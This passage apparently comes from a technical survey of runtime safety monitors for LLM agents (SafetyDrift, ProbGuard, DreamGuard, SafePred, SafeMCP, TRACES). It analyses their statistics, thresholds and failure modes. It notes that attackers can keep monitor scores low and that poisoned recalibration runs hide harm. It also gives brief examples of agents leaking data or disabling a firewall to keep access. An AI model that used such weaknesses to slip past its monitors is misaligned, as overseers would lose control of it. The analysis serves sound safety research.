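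Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels: Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated. If an agent reads customer emails that contain personal details, the risk is Mild because the data is sensitive. It stays Mild if the agent saves the details to a file. If the agent then emails a summary to someone outside, the level goes directly from Mild to Violated, because the agent has combined sensitive data with an irreversible use of the network.

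Dhodapkar and Pishori had Claude Sonnet carry out 40 simulated tasks several times each, which produced 357 runs averaging 8.3 steps. They estimated the transition probabilities from 285 runs and kept the other 72 for testing.

The chain for all tasks together gave an odd result. The five-step risk was 46% from Mild but only 30% from Critical. The explanation is that Mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation, while Critical states came from every kind of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each type of task:

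| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Five-step risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from Mild, 97% from Elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any state |

Before each action, the monitor updates the agent's state, looks up the risk for that state and type of task, and intervenes if the risk is above a threshold. The lookup takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond. On the test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false positive rate of 11.8%. Claude Haiku, judging each action separately, detected 52.6% with 38.2% false positives. Seeing the last three actions raised both figures, to 57.9% and 47.1%. (A neural forecast, *DreamGuard*, later reached 96.3% and 3.7% on held-out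 runs from the same collection.)

### What the type of task explains

A much simpler monitor could probably have matched SafetyDrift's score. The test set had 38 runs with a violation and 34 without. Dhodapkar and Pishori kept the proportions of task types and violations the same in both parts of the data. The test runs therefore included about 20 communication tasks, all with violations, and about 20 data-handling tasks, 16 of them with violations. A rule that raised the alarm on every task of these two types, regardless of what the agent did, would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly the same rates as SafetyDrift.

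The match doesn't prove that the monitor behaved like this rule, but other results suggest that it did. In data handling, the five-step risk was at least 56% from every state, so any threshold below 56% flags every run. A version of the monitor that also used the previous state predicted the next state more accurately (81.6% of the time instead of 75.3%), but its detection and false positive rates were the same. The crude rule would give more warning than the monitor, because it could flag a run before the first step.

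A second problem is that SafetyDrift's classifier can't analyze what an email says, so an agent that removes every customer's name before sending a summary gets the same label as one that attaches the whole database. The communication tasks included client correspondence and press releases, which are meant to be sent, so an agent that has read a sensitive file during such a task can hardly finish it without being labeled as committing a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the 100% rate.

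It also makes the comparison with Claude Haiku unfair. The same kind of classification produced both the labels and the states that the monitor tracks, whereas Haiku had to use its own criteria for a violation. If Haiku correctly approved a harmless email, the scoring could count that as a miss.

With 38 violations, the 95% confidence intervals are 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false positives. Even these ranges may be too optimistic for new tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the data by run, with about nine runs of each task, so most test runs were probably repeats of tasks already used to fit the chain. A more convincing test would use new tasks of a single type, with roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful runs.

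### Whether every agent eventually causes harm

Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. In their data, 186 of the 357 runs contained a violation. The conclusion follows from the structure of the chain, as in the three-state example, and would hold even if only one step in a million led to harm.

Violation is certain because the chain has no other way to end. They attribute the certainty to a design in which data exposure and tool power can never fall. That contributes, since an agent that has read a password stays exposed for the rest of the run. But violation would still be certain if an Exposed agent could return to Safe, because it would have endless chances to become Exposed again.

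Real agents finish their tasks and stop. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' records to estimate their reliability, uses two absorbing states, one for success and one for failure. Suppose we add a Finished state to the example. At each step, a Safe agent enters it with probability 0.1 and an Exposed agent with probability 0.2, and the probability of staying in the current state falls by the same amount. The chance of ever violating safety would then drop from 100% to 33% for an agent that starts Exposed and to 22% for one that starts Safe. The five-step risk for an agent that starts Exposed would also drop, from 41% to 28%, so leaving out the end of the task can distort short forecasts too.

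Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the relevant figure is the risk within the expected length of the task. Their certainty result is best read as applying to an agent that keeps working forever with the same tools and the same probability of a mistake.

### ProbGuard's predicates and counts

SafetyDrift's three quantities suit office work but cannot represent a lit stove. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) lets a designer write predicates for each domain, which are statements that are either true or false at each step. The state is the list of their values.

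One example in ProbGuard is a rule that a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule needs three predicates, which record whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The hazard is the state in which the stove is on, the robot is out of the kitchen, and the limit has passed. ProbGuard converts past runs into sequences of such states and counts the transitions between them. In the example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and 31 of these led to a state with the stove on, a probability of 16.85%.

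Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything that has not happened yet, with the same bad consequences as a prior of zero. ProbGuard therefore adds a small number α, normally 1, to the counts:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

Here, nᵢⱼ is the number of transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total number from state i, and kᵢ is the number of possible transitions from state i. If four transitions were possible from the robot's state, the probability of turning the stove on would become 32/188, or 17.0%, and an unobserved transition would get 1/188, or 0.5%. Transitions that the designer has ruled out, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination, keep a probability of zero.

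A Markov chain does not track how long something has lasted, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state for rules with deadlines. If a car must stop within ten seconds of detecting a yellow light, the countdown starts when the light turns yellow, and stopping cancels it. If the countdown runs out, the chain enters an absorbing violation state.

ProbGuard's method depends heavily on good predicates. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) applied it to records of SWE-agent, a coding agent for which nobody had written predicates, and used the agent's current activity as the state instead. The method scored 0.683, against 0.799 for the paper's own approach. The paper attributes the lower score to each state having too few visits for a reliable estimate.

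### How many runs a forecast needs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also work out how many runs would be enough to trust a forecast. The guarantee has this form:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

p is the true probability that the agent stays safe, and p̂ is the chain's estimate. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a team that collected enough runs would have at least a 95% chance of getting an estimate within 10 percentage points of the truth.

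Small errors in the transition probabilities can grow over a forecast. In the three-state example, raising the Exposed-to-Violated probability from 10% to 12% raises the five-step risk from 41% to 47%. The conditioning number, B, limits how much such errors can grow. The required number of visits to each state rises roughly with B²/ε².

For household tasks, B was at most 481, and the guarantee required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because a car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of steps, and the guarantee required too many runs to be practical. Leaving out the smoothing reduced the number of runs to between 185 and 1,016, but it narrowed the guarantee and required assuming that transitions missing from the data never happen.

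Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs for each task or driving scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to their test results. They wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with a realistic amount of data.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee depends on two assumptions. The recorded runs must come from the same agent and the same mix of situations as the monitored run. The predicates must also contain everything relevant to what happens next. If a robot leaves the kitchen sooner when its user sounds impatient, and no predicate records the user's tone, more runs will only give a more precise average over patient and impatient users.

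### Early warnings and what to do with them

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard raised the alarm before every violation. These results show that the method can work on another kind of system, but they don't show that it can predict an LLM agent's behavior.

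The alarm's usefulness depended on the threshold θ, the lowest acceptable probability of staying safe. With θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on a separate set of safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios. The average was under a second in three of them, and the shortest was less than the tenth of a second that one check takes. At θ = 0.5, the false positive rate was 75%. The longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, came with θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised the alarm on every safe drive, so the alarm could not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

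Wang, Poskitt and colleagues monitored a simulated robot running GPT-4o-mini on household tasks and compared two responses to an alarm. The monitor either halted the run or added a warning to the prompt and let the agent choose again. The warning included the safety rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
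| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With θ = 0.9, halting cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about a sixth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. In every 100 runs, there were about 38 fewer unsafe runs and 49 fewer completed tasks. Re-prompting at the same threshold cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completions, with about 27 fewer unsafe runs and 12 fewer completed tasks in every 100 runs.

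Re-prompting was also better than halting at θ = 0.5 on both measures. A false alarm that halts the run always leaves the task unfinished, whereas a re-prompted agent can check the stove and carry on. But re-prompting works only if the agent acts on the warning. At θ = 0.9, the re-prompted robot still had more than five times as many unsafe runs as the halted one, so halting is the better choice where a single accident would be very serious.

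### Adding new runs to the record

During a run, SafetyDrift and ProbGuard make only state updates. They track which state the agent has reached and look up the risk calculated beforehand for that state. If ten robots in a row left a stove burning, the eleventh would start with the same forecast as the first.

In principle, a team can revise the model simply by adding the new transitions to the old counts and recalculating. Suppose the record contains 98 steps from the Exposed state, 9 of which led to a violation. With smoothing, the estimated probability is (9 + 1)/(98 + 2), or 10%, as in the three-state example. If the team then records another 50 steps from Exposed, 20 of which lead to a violation, the estimate becomes (29 + 1)/(148 + 2), or 20%. The risk of a violation within five steps rises from 41% to 67% when starting from Exposed, and from 15% to 26% when starting from Safe.

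This applies Bayes' rule to the transition probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that smoothed counts give the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. When α is 1, the starting assumption is that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely.

The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a monitor would leave out if it reported only a five-step risk of 41%. After the first 98 steps, a 95% interval for the probability of moving from Exposed to Violated runs from about 5% to 17%, so the interval for the five-step risk runs from a little over 20% to about 60%.

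Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, build the uncertainty into the monitor. Their model, designed for systems such as autonomous aircraft, stores each transition probability as an interval and updates it as more transitions are counted. The monitor reports the highest risk compatible with the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within them, the reported risk is never lower than the risk calculated from the true probabilities. In the example, the monitor would report a risk of about 60% at first and lower that estimate only if further runs justified it.

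The revision can even happen while an agent is working. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a prototype that updates its transition probabilities from observed frequencies after each step, then recalculates the chance of success or failure. Koohestani connected it to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, to show that the approach is feasible. Whether these updates predict harm better than a fixed chain is still an open question. One run adds few transitions, so it would barely change probabilities estimated from a lot of data, but a single unusual step could change them greatly when there is little data.

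### When the agent has changed

Adding counts makes sense only if the agent behaves the same way in the old and new runs. In the example, about 10% of the first 98 steps led to violations, compared with 40% of the next 50. Chance would almost never produce such a difference, so the agent or its tasks have probably changed. The combined estimate of 20% then describes neither the old agent nor the new one. At 40% per step, the five-step risk from Exposed is 92%, rather than the 67% implied by the combined estimate.

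Agents change often, for example when a company switches to a newer model, adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, which is unrelated to the SafetyDrift monitor, argues that certifying a coding agent once, at release, is not enough. Ordinary adaptation, such as tuning the agent to a company's code, can bring unsafe behaviour back while task performance stays the same or improves. A team that watches only task performance would then have no reason to doubt its counts from past runs.

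The monitor also changes the record. If it halts every run that becomes Exposed, nobody sees what those agents would have done next, and counting the halted runs as safe would make Exposed look harmless. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* avoids this mistake by counting only the transitions that happened before an interruption, but the chain still gets no new evidence about what follows Exposed, the most important state.

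A team can look for changes before combining counts. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks whether the chain reproduces how long successful runs took, and whether knowing the previous state as well as the present one would improve the predictions. If a chain fails either check, the team should divide the runs into more uniform groups or describe the states differently. SafetyDrift's chain would probably fail the second check, since Dhodapkar and Pishori's statistical test rejected the assumption that only the present state matters.

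*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a more direct comparison whenever a system changes. The team gives the old and new versions the same requests and measures how often the outcome differs:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

g(x) is the kind of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, asking a human or taking an action. If 12 of 100 requests have different outcomes, D is 0.12 and the team knows which 12 to inspect. The change may be an improvement. D also misses changes within one kind of outcome, so if both versions send an email but only the new one includes a password, it registers no difference.

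Once a team knows that the agent has changed, it can discard the old counts or let them fade. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the second method to track how a model's ability to solve problems changes during training. Applied to a safety record, it would multiply the old smoothed counts by a number λ between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones:

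new count = λ · old count + latest transitions

With λ = 0.5, the estimate in the example becomes 25%, and with λ = 0.1 it becomes 35%, closer to the new agent's 40%. But fast forgetting works badly for rare accidents. If a violation follows one step in 1,000 and the record effectively covers only the latest 100 steps, the record contains no violations about 90% of the time, and the estimated risk then comes almost entirely from the smoothing.

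## Forecasting harm with a world model and deciding when to intervene

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard sort every situation into a limited set of states and count what earlier agents did next. Suppose some of those agents leaked confidential files by email, and a new agent proposes to create a public link to such a file. The counts cover this action only if an earlier agent also created such a link or a designer has already put links and emails in the same category.

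A world model predicts the state that would follow from a proposed action, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and a monitor can then score how dangerous that state is. Learned world models represent states and actions as lists of numbers, and similar descriptions usually get similar numbers. The model can therefore treat a new action, such as creating a public link, much like a familiar one, such as emailing an outsider. It can also mistakenly treat `terraform destroy`, which deletes infrastructure, like `terraform plan`, which only previews changes, because the two commands differ by one word.

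### From a predicted state to a decision

*DreamGuard*, published in August 2026, builds its world model to be small and fast. Before each action, a language model with fixed weights converts the instruction I, the latest observation oₜ and the proposed action aₜ into lists of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of fixed size from step to step, then predicts the next state:

zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, oₜ)

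hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, zₜ, aₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ ~ p(z | hₜ₊₁)

Here, hₜ summarises the run so far, zₜ is what the latest observation adds, and "~" means a random draw. ẑₜ₊₁ is the network's guess at what the next observation would add if the agent took the action. The predicted state ŝₜ₊₁ consists of hₜ₊₁ and ẑₜ₊₁, and two further networks turn it into scores between 0 and 1:

hazₜ = g₁(ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ, I)

preₜ = g₂(ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ, I)

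The hazard score, hazₜ, estimates whether this action would itself cause harm, and the accumulating-risk score, preₜ, estimates whether the run is approaching harm. The developers first trained the network to predict a numerical form of the next observation, then trained both scores on runs with the first hazardous step labelled. The training target for preₜ is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at any earlier step.

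Early signs of danger are weak, so DreamGuard averages preₜ over time in two ways and combines the averages with the hazard score:

emaₜ = β · emaₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · preₜ

winₜ = the mean of the last W values of pre

Sₜ = 1 − (1 − w₁·hazₜ)(1 − w₂·emaₜ)(1 − w₃·winₜ)

The first average gives older scores gradually less weight, while the second excludes scores older than W steps. The formula for Sₜ is called a noisy-or because one high input is enough to make the result high. Several moderate inputs can have the same effect. Suppose β is 0.5, W is 3, all the weights are 1, and the first three accumulating-risk scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are 0.34 and 0.30. With a hazard score of only 0.05, Sₜ is 1 − 0.95 × 0.66 × 0.70, or 0.56.

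A noisy-or gives a true probability only if its inputs are independent causes of harm. Both averages here come from the same scores, so Sₜ counts some evidence twice, and a value of 0.56 doesn't mean a 56% chance of harm. It has meaning only in comparison with a threshold:

- If hazₜ ≥ λ_block, DreamGuard blocks the action.
- Otherwise, if Sₜ ≥ λ_hold, it holds the action, which interrupts the run for a more cautious response.
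- Otherwise, the action passes.

### DreamGuard on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The developers trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on SafetyDrift's office runs. They tested it on other runs from that collection and, with the same thresholds, on three collections that mostly cover attacks and other immediate dangers. The figures are percentages.

| Test data | Unsafe runs caught | False positive rate | F1 | Best rival's F1 |
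|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3 | 3.7 | 96.4 | 87.1 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 29.4 | 74.9 | 80.0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2 | 13.6 | 82.1 | 70.4 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2 | 9.8 | 82.9 | 79.1 |

On the SafetyDrift data, DreamGuard also intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs. On AgentDojo, two other systems had a higher F1 than DreamGuard: AgentDoG-1.5, a model trained to judge agents, and Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, with 78.3.

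The SafetyDrift test was probably very small. The detection and false positive rates of all seven systems in *DreamGuard*'s comparison fit fractions of 27, which suggests 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. DreamGuard would then have caught 26 of the unsafe runs and raised one false alarm, and the 95% confidence intervals would be 81% to almost 100% for detection and about 0% to 19% for false positives. But five of the other systems have published F1 scores a few points higher than these counts imply, and their early-warning rates fit 31 unsafe runs, so the comparison of warning times may not have used the same runs for every system.

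Although the test is small, DreamGuard's one false alarm is clearly better than the nine raised by the closest competing method. But DreamGuard may have learned to recognise the type of task, since both of its scores take the instruction as an input. A crude rule that flags every communication or data-handling task would catch about as many violations, with about three false alarms in a test of this size.

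The timing of the alarms also suggests that DreamGuard recognises types of task. It intervened 3.63 steps before the hazard on average, but its training target for accumulating risk was zero at any point more than three steps before the hazard. At least some of its successful warnings therefore came at steps where its training labels would show no risk yet.

One of the published examples raises doubts about the labels too. An agent had to update a vulnerable Python package. The combined score stayed below 0.35 for seven steps and had dropped to 0.007 by the time the agent proposed a web request to PyPI. It then jumped to 0.92, and DreamGuard held the request, which the labels mark as the first hazard. But looking up a package on PyPI is an ordinary part of updating it, and SafetyDrift's rules don't consider what a request contains.

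### What each part contributes

The developers removed parts of DreamGuard one at a time and tested each resulting version on ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks, misuse of credentials and similar risks. "Early" is the share of unsafe runs in which the system intervened before the hazardous step.

| Version | F1 | Caught | False positives | Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.9 | 77.2 | 9.8 | 34.8 |
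| No recurrent summary | 74.7 | 100.0 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Scores the present state, not the predicted one | 76.3 | 76.1 | 25.4 | 43.2 |
| No hazard score | 52.1 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| No accumulating-risk score | 80.9 | 83.4 | 24.9 | 25.8 |
| No averaging over time | 77.8 | 70.1 | 10.9 | 34.2 |
| No training on next observations | 70.3 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| No training on hazard labels | 77.1 | 64.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |

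The third row is the most direct test of forecasting. Predicting the next state barely changed how many unsafe runs DreamGuard caught, but it cut the false positive rate from 25.4% to 9.8%. The hazard score matters most for detection, as expected when most dangers in the collection are immediate. The 34.8% in the last column does not by itself indicate failure, because an intervention at the hazardous step still comes before the action.

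Each version has its own thresholds, so the table mixes the effect of removing a part with the effect of changing the thresholds. Removing the accumulating-risk score can't raise Sₜ, so the version without it must have raised more alarms because its threshold was lower relative to its scores. Comparing the versions at equal false positive rates would isolate what each part contributes.

*DreamGuard* also includes a live test, in which a GPT-5.1 agent worked through 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases with simulated tools. With no guardrail, 18.75% of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 94.23% of the benign ones. With DreamGuard, these rates were 72.92% and 90.38%, so 26 more unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed two fewer benign ones. With TS-Guard, a model that checks individual steps, the agent completed as many benign cases as with DreamGuard, but 66.67% of the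 unsafe cases ended safely, three fewer than with DreamGuard.

### Forecasts written in words

A language model can also serve as the world model and write its forecast as text. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer. At each step, the forecasting model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the current plan, the last seven steps and a list of safety rules. It writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the task. It then lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score exceeds a threshold, the agent gets written advice, revises its plan and proposes a new action.

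In one case, a command asked for an administrator's password, and the agent was about to enter the placeholder "password". The world model forecast that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After receiving the advice, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to type the real password.

On 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which a GPT-4o agent followed the rules from 87.0% to 99.0%, and task success rose from 22.0% to 35.0%. On WASP, which tests agents against instructions planted on websites, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. Chen and colleagues took the safety rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so SafePred's rules already described what the tests would count as a violation.

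There is little evidence that looking further ahead helped. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The unprotected agent already complied in 93.2% of them, so SafePred had only three violations to prevent, and it prevented all three. They also report a success rate of 35.0% on these tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 44 gives that rate. Their other figures imply 11 successes, or 25.0%. Without the long-term forecast, the agent succeeded in 22.7%, one task fewer.

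*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) runs the forecast on the server that supplies an agent with tools. For each tool call, an 8-billion-parameter model writes a prediction of the resulting state and labels it safe, unsafe or critical. A state is critical if it is still safe but an available tool could cause disaster. SafeMCP blocks the call if the predicted state is unsafe. Otherwise it lets the call run, then removes dangerous tools from the agent's list for the next step. For example, an agent that has gained administrator access might switch off a firewall to keep its connection. If the tool for switching off the firewall has been removed, the agent can open a single port instead.

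Formally, the agent should see only the set of actions

Φ* = {a : P(sₜ₊₁ is unsafe | sₜ, a) = 0}

Few real tools have zero probability of causing harm, so in practice which ones stay depends on the model's judgement. Removing a whole tool is also crude, because the same deletion tool can erase a temporary file or a customer database.

On ToolEmu, a set of 144 instructions with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised a GPT-4o agent's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its usefulness from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. Wang and colleagues trained the model partly on ToolEmu's tools, and they leave transfer to new domains with little local data to future work. Training the model to predict next states reduced the score for harmful behaviour from 0.26 to 0.19 on AgentHarm, which includes harmful and harmless requests.

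Written forecasts become less reliable further ahead. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on recorded runs, asking each to predict whether the current action or a later one would be risky. Several models identified a much smaller share of risky actions after the first step, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions are safe, so a model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

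### Scoring the run so far

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, estimate future harm without predicting the next state. An "observer" language model reads the agent's run, and TRACES takes its internal activity at each action as input. A first network compares this activity with eight learned patterns. A recurrent network then tracks how the patterns change and estimates

qₜ = P(the whole run will be unsafe | steps 1 to t)

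TRACES needs only one label per run, safe or unsafe, which takes much less work than marking the first hazardous step. In training, every step of a safe run has a target of 0. In an unsafe run, the target is 1, but the early steps carry little weight.

On ATBench, a collection of 1,000 runs, the best version classified 85.5% of complete test runs correctly. It flagged 41.4% of the unsafe runs before their last step. Li and colleagues also compared the scores of safe and unsafe runs after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps. On average, a random unsafe run had a 77.9% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one. This rose to 82.2% with a different observer, compared with 62.9% for the best rival and 50% for guessing.

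One of the learned patterns appears when a tool returns an irrelevant web page and the agent carries on. Of the steps that matched it best, 96.7% came from unsafe runs. This pattern is a plausible warning sign, but it may also be an artifact of how the benchmark simulates its tools. TRACES did worse on ASSE-Security when Li and colleagues trained it on ATBench than when they trained it on ASSE-Security itself. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 77.1%, and the separation measure fell from 96.9% to 69.7%. The share of unsafe runs flagged early rose from 56.3% to 78.8%, probably because the transferred version raised more alarms overall.

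*DreamGuard* includes new tests of TRACES and SafePred, but not of SafeMCP. Each pair of percentages gives the share of unsafe runs caught, then the false positive rate.

| System | Seconds per check | SafetyDrift | ASSE-Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.016–0.034 | 96.3 / 3.7 | 77.2 / 9.8 |
| TRACES | 0.066–0.106 | 96.3 / 33.3 | 72.8 / 36.1 |
| SafePred | 7.3–19.4 | 37.0 / 44.4 | 14.7 / 30.8 |

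The difference in speed is large enough to trust. Chen and colleagues' own measurements also show that SafePred roughly tripled the time per task and raised the average number of tokens from about 133,000 to 248,000.

The error rates are harder to compare with each system's original results. TRACES had an F1 of 95.6 to 98.2 on ASSE-Security when its developers trained it on that collection. In the new test, after training on SafetyDrift, its F1 was 70.7. SafePred's designers built it to read screens, with rules suited to the benchmark, but in the new test it had to judge records of tool calls. The new tests therefore measure the systems in DreamGuard's setting, and each might do better in the setting it was designed for.

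### Choosing a threshold from safe runs

A forecast becomes a decision only through a threshold, and DreamGuard sets its thresholds by split-conformal calibration. The developers put aside some safe runs that they hadn't used for training and record the highest score, Mᵢ, that each one reaches at any step. They sort these n maximums from smallest to largest and use the one in position k as the threshold:

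k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the alarm budget, the share of safe runs on which the team will accept a false alarm. With 99 safe runs and a budget of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 maximums.

This works because, if a new safe run comes from the same source as the 99, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. The argument doesn't require the scores to be true probabilities, so it holds even though Sₜ counts some evidence twice.

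Using each run's maximum matters because a long run has many chances to trigger an alarm. If a team set the threshold so that 5% of individual safe steps exceeded it, a safe run of 20 independent steps would have a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the team might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. The method also needs at least 19 runs. With fewer, no maximum is high enough for a 5% budget, so *DreamGuard*'s formula uses the largest one. With 10 runs, that gives a false positive rate of about 9%.

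Calibrating an alarm threshold on safe runs does not limit how many hazards it misses. If a model gives safe and unsafe runs similar scores, a threshold that flags 5% of safe runs will catch only about 5% of unsafe ones.

### When the guarantee fails

The argument about the 100 places requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of task breaks this condition. DreamGuard's thresholds came from office runs and gave 3.7% false positives on similar runs, but 29.4% on AgentDojo, where unfamiliar tasks pushed the scores of many safe runs above a threshold.

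A change in the agent can do the same. If a new model takes 24 steps to do work that took the old one eight, each run has three times as many chances to reach a high score, so the false positive rate can rise even if every step is as safe as before. Attackers can also choose actions that keep the score low, which lets more harm through without changing the false positive rate.

The actual false-alarm rate in a new setting can also be far below the budget. DreamGuard set α to 0.6 in its live test, which allows false alarms on up to 60% of safe runs. The agent still completed 47 of the 52 benign tasks, so the true rate was probably much lower.

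The usual remedy is to recalibrate on recent safe runs from the new setting, as *DreamGuard* suggests. Someone has to confirm that those runs were safe, because a harmful run with a high score would raise the threshold and make similar harm harder to detect.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

A guardrail can respond to an alarm in several ways:

- It can block the action and let the agent try another. This suits actions that nobody can undo.
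- It can pause the run until a person has looked at it.
- It can have the agent ask the user for a missing fact or permission, as with the administrator's password.
- It can have the agent repair the hazard and carry on, for example by wiping the plate before serving the food.

The right threshold depends on the response. Suppose an intervention always prevents the harm, a needless one costs C, and the harm would cost L. Intervening is worthwhile if the probability of harm, p, satisfies

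p · L > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a leak would set work back 40 hours and a needless pause would set it back ten minutes, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is above about 0.4%. If a needless block would instead ruin a four-hour task, the threshold is 9%. Wiping a clean plate wastes only a few seconds, so a robot should wipe a plate even if there is only a small chance that it's dirty. This calculation requires a probability, and DreamGuard's combined score is not one.

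False alarms can outnumber correct ones when harm is rare. If one run in 100 were unsafe, DreamGuard's error rates on the SafetyDrift data would produce about 96 correct alarms and 366 false ones over 10,000 runs, so about four out of five alarms would be false. With its error rates on AgentDojo, 97% would be false. A person who has to review each alarm may soon start approving them without looking.

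An automatic response avoids that burden but has its own drawbacks. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to forecast the result of each action that needed a check. Their system blocked the actions that the model flagged as dangerous and made the agent revise them. They tested it on simulated office work and the household tasks in *IS-Bench*. The table gives scores without forecasts, then with them.

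| Model | Office safety | Office completion | Household Safe Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

Office safety improved for every model, but household safety clearly improved only for Gemini. The checks multiplied the number of tokens by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks. Making the forecast optional used fewer tokens but helped little. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of office runs and at most 16% of household runs, and office safety fell for two of the four models. This resembles ProbGuard's result that re-prompting an agent preserves more of its work than halting it but prevents less harm.

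Zhao and colleagues altered the forecasts to test whether their content mattered. When they reversed every forecast, Qwen broke few rules because it could hardly do anything. Its office completion score fell sharply to 13.7, while its safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with the genuine forecasts.

Better forecasts didn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with the real result of each action, found by first running it in an isolated copy of the environment. With these results, Qwen scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, slightly below its scores with ordinary forecasts. Knowing what an action does is not enough if the agent ignores the implications a few steps later. A forecast can even make an agent less careful. In one office run, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and acted without checking further.

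## Checking for a hazard before acting

A forecast uses only the information an agent already has, but the agent can often gather more before it acts. In the database example, a cautious reading of three clues gave a 29% probability that the database was live. Before acting on that estimate, the agent could open the configuration file, preview the reset, run it on a copy or ask the owner. Each check takes time, and some can cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

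### What a check is worth

Suppose a successful reset is worth 5, destroying live data costs 100, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that resetting a live database always destroys valuable data. The agent has three options:

- Reset at once: 0.71 × 5 − 0.29 × 100 = −25.45
- Refuse: 0
- Check, and reset only if the database is a test copy: 0.71 × 5 − 1 = 2.55

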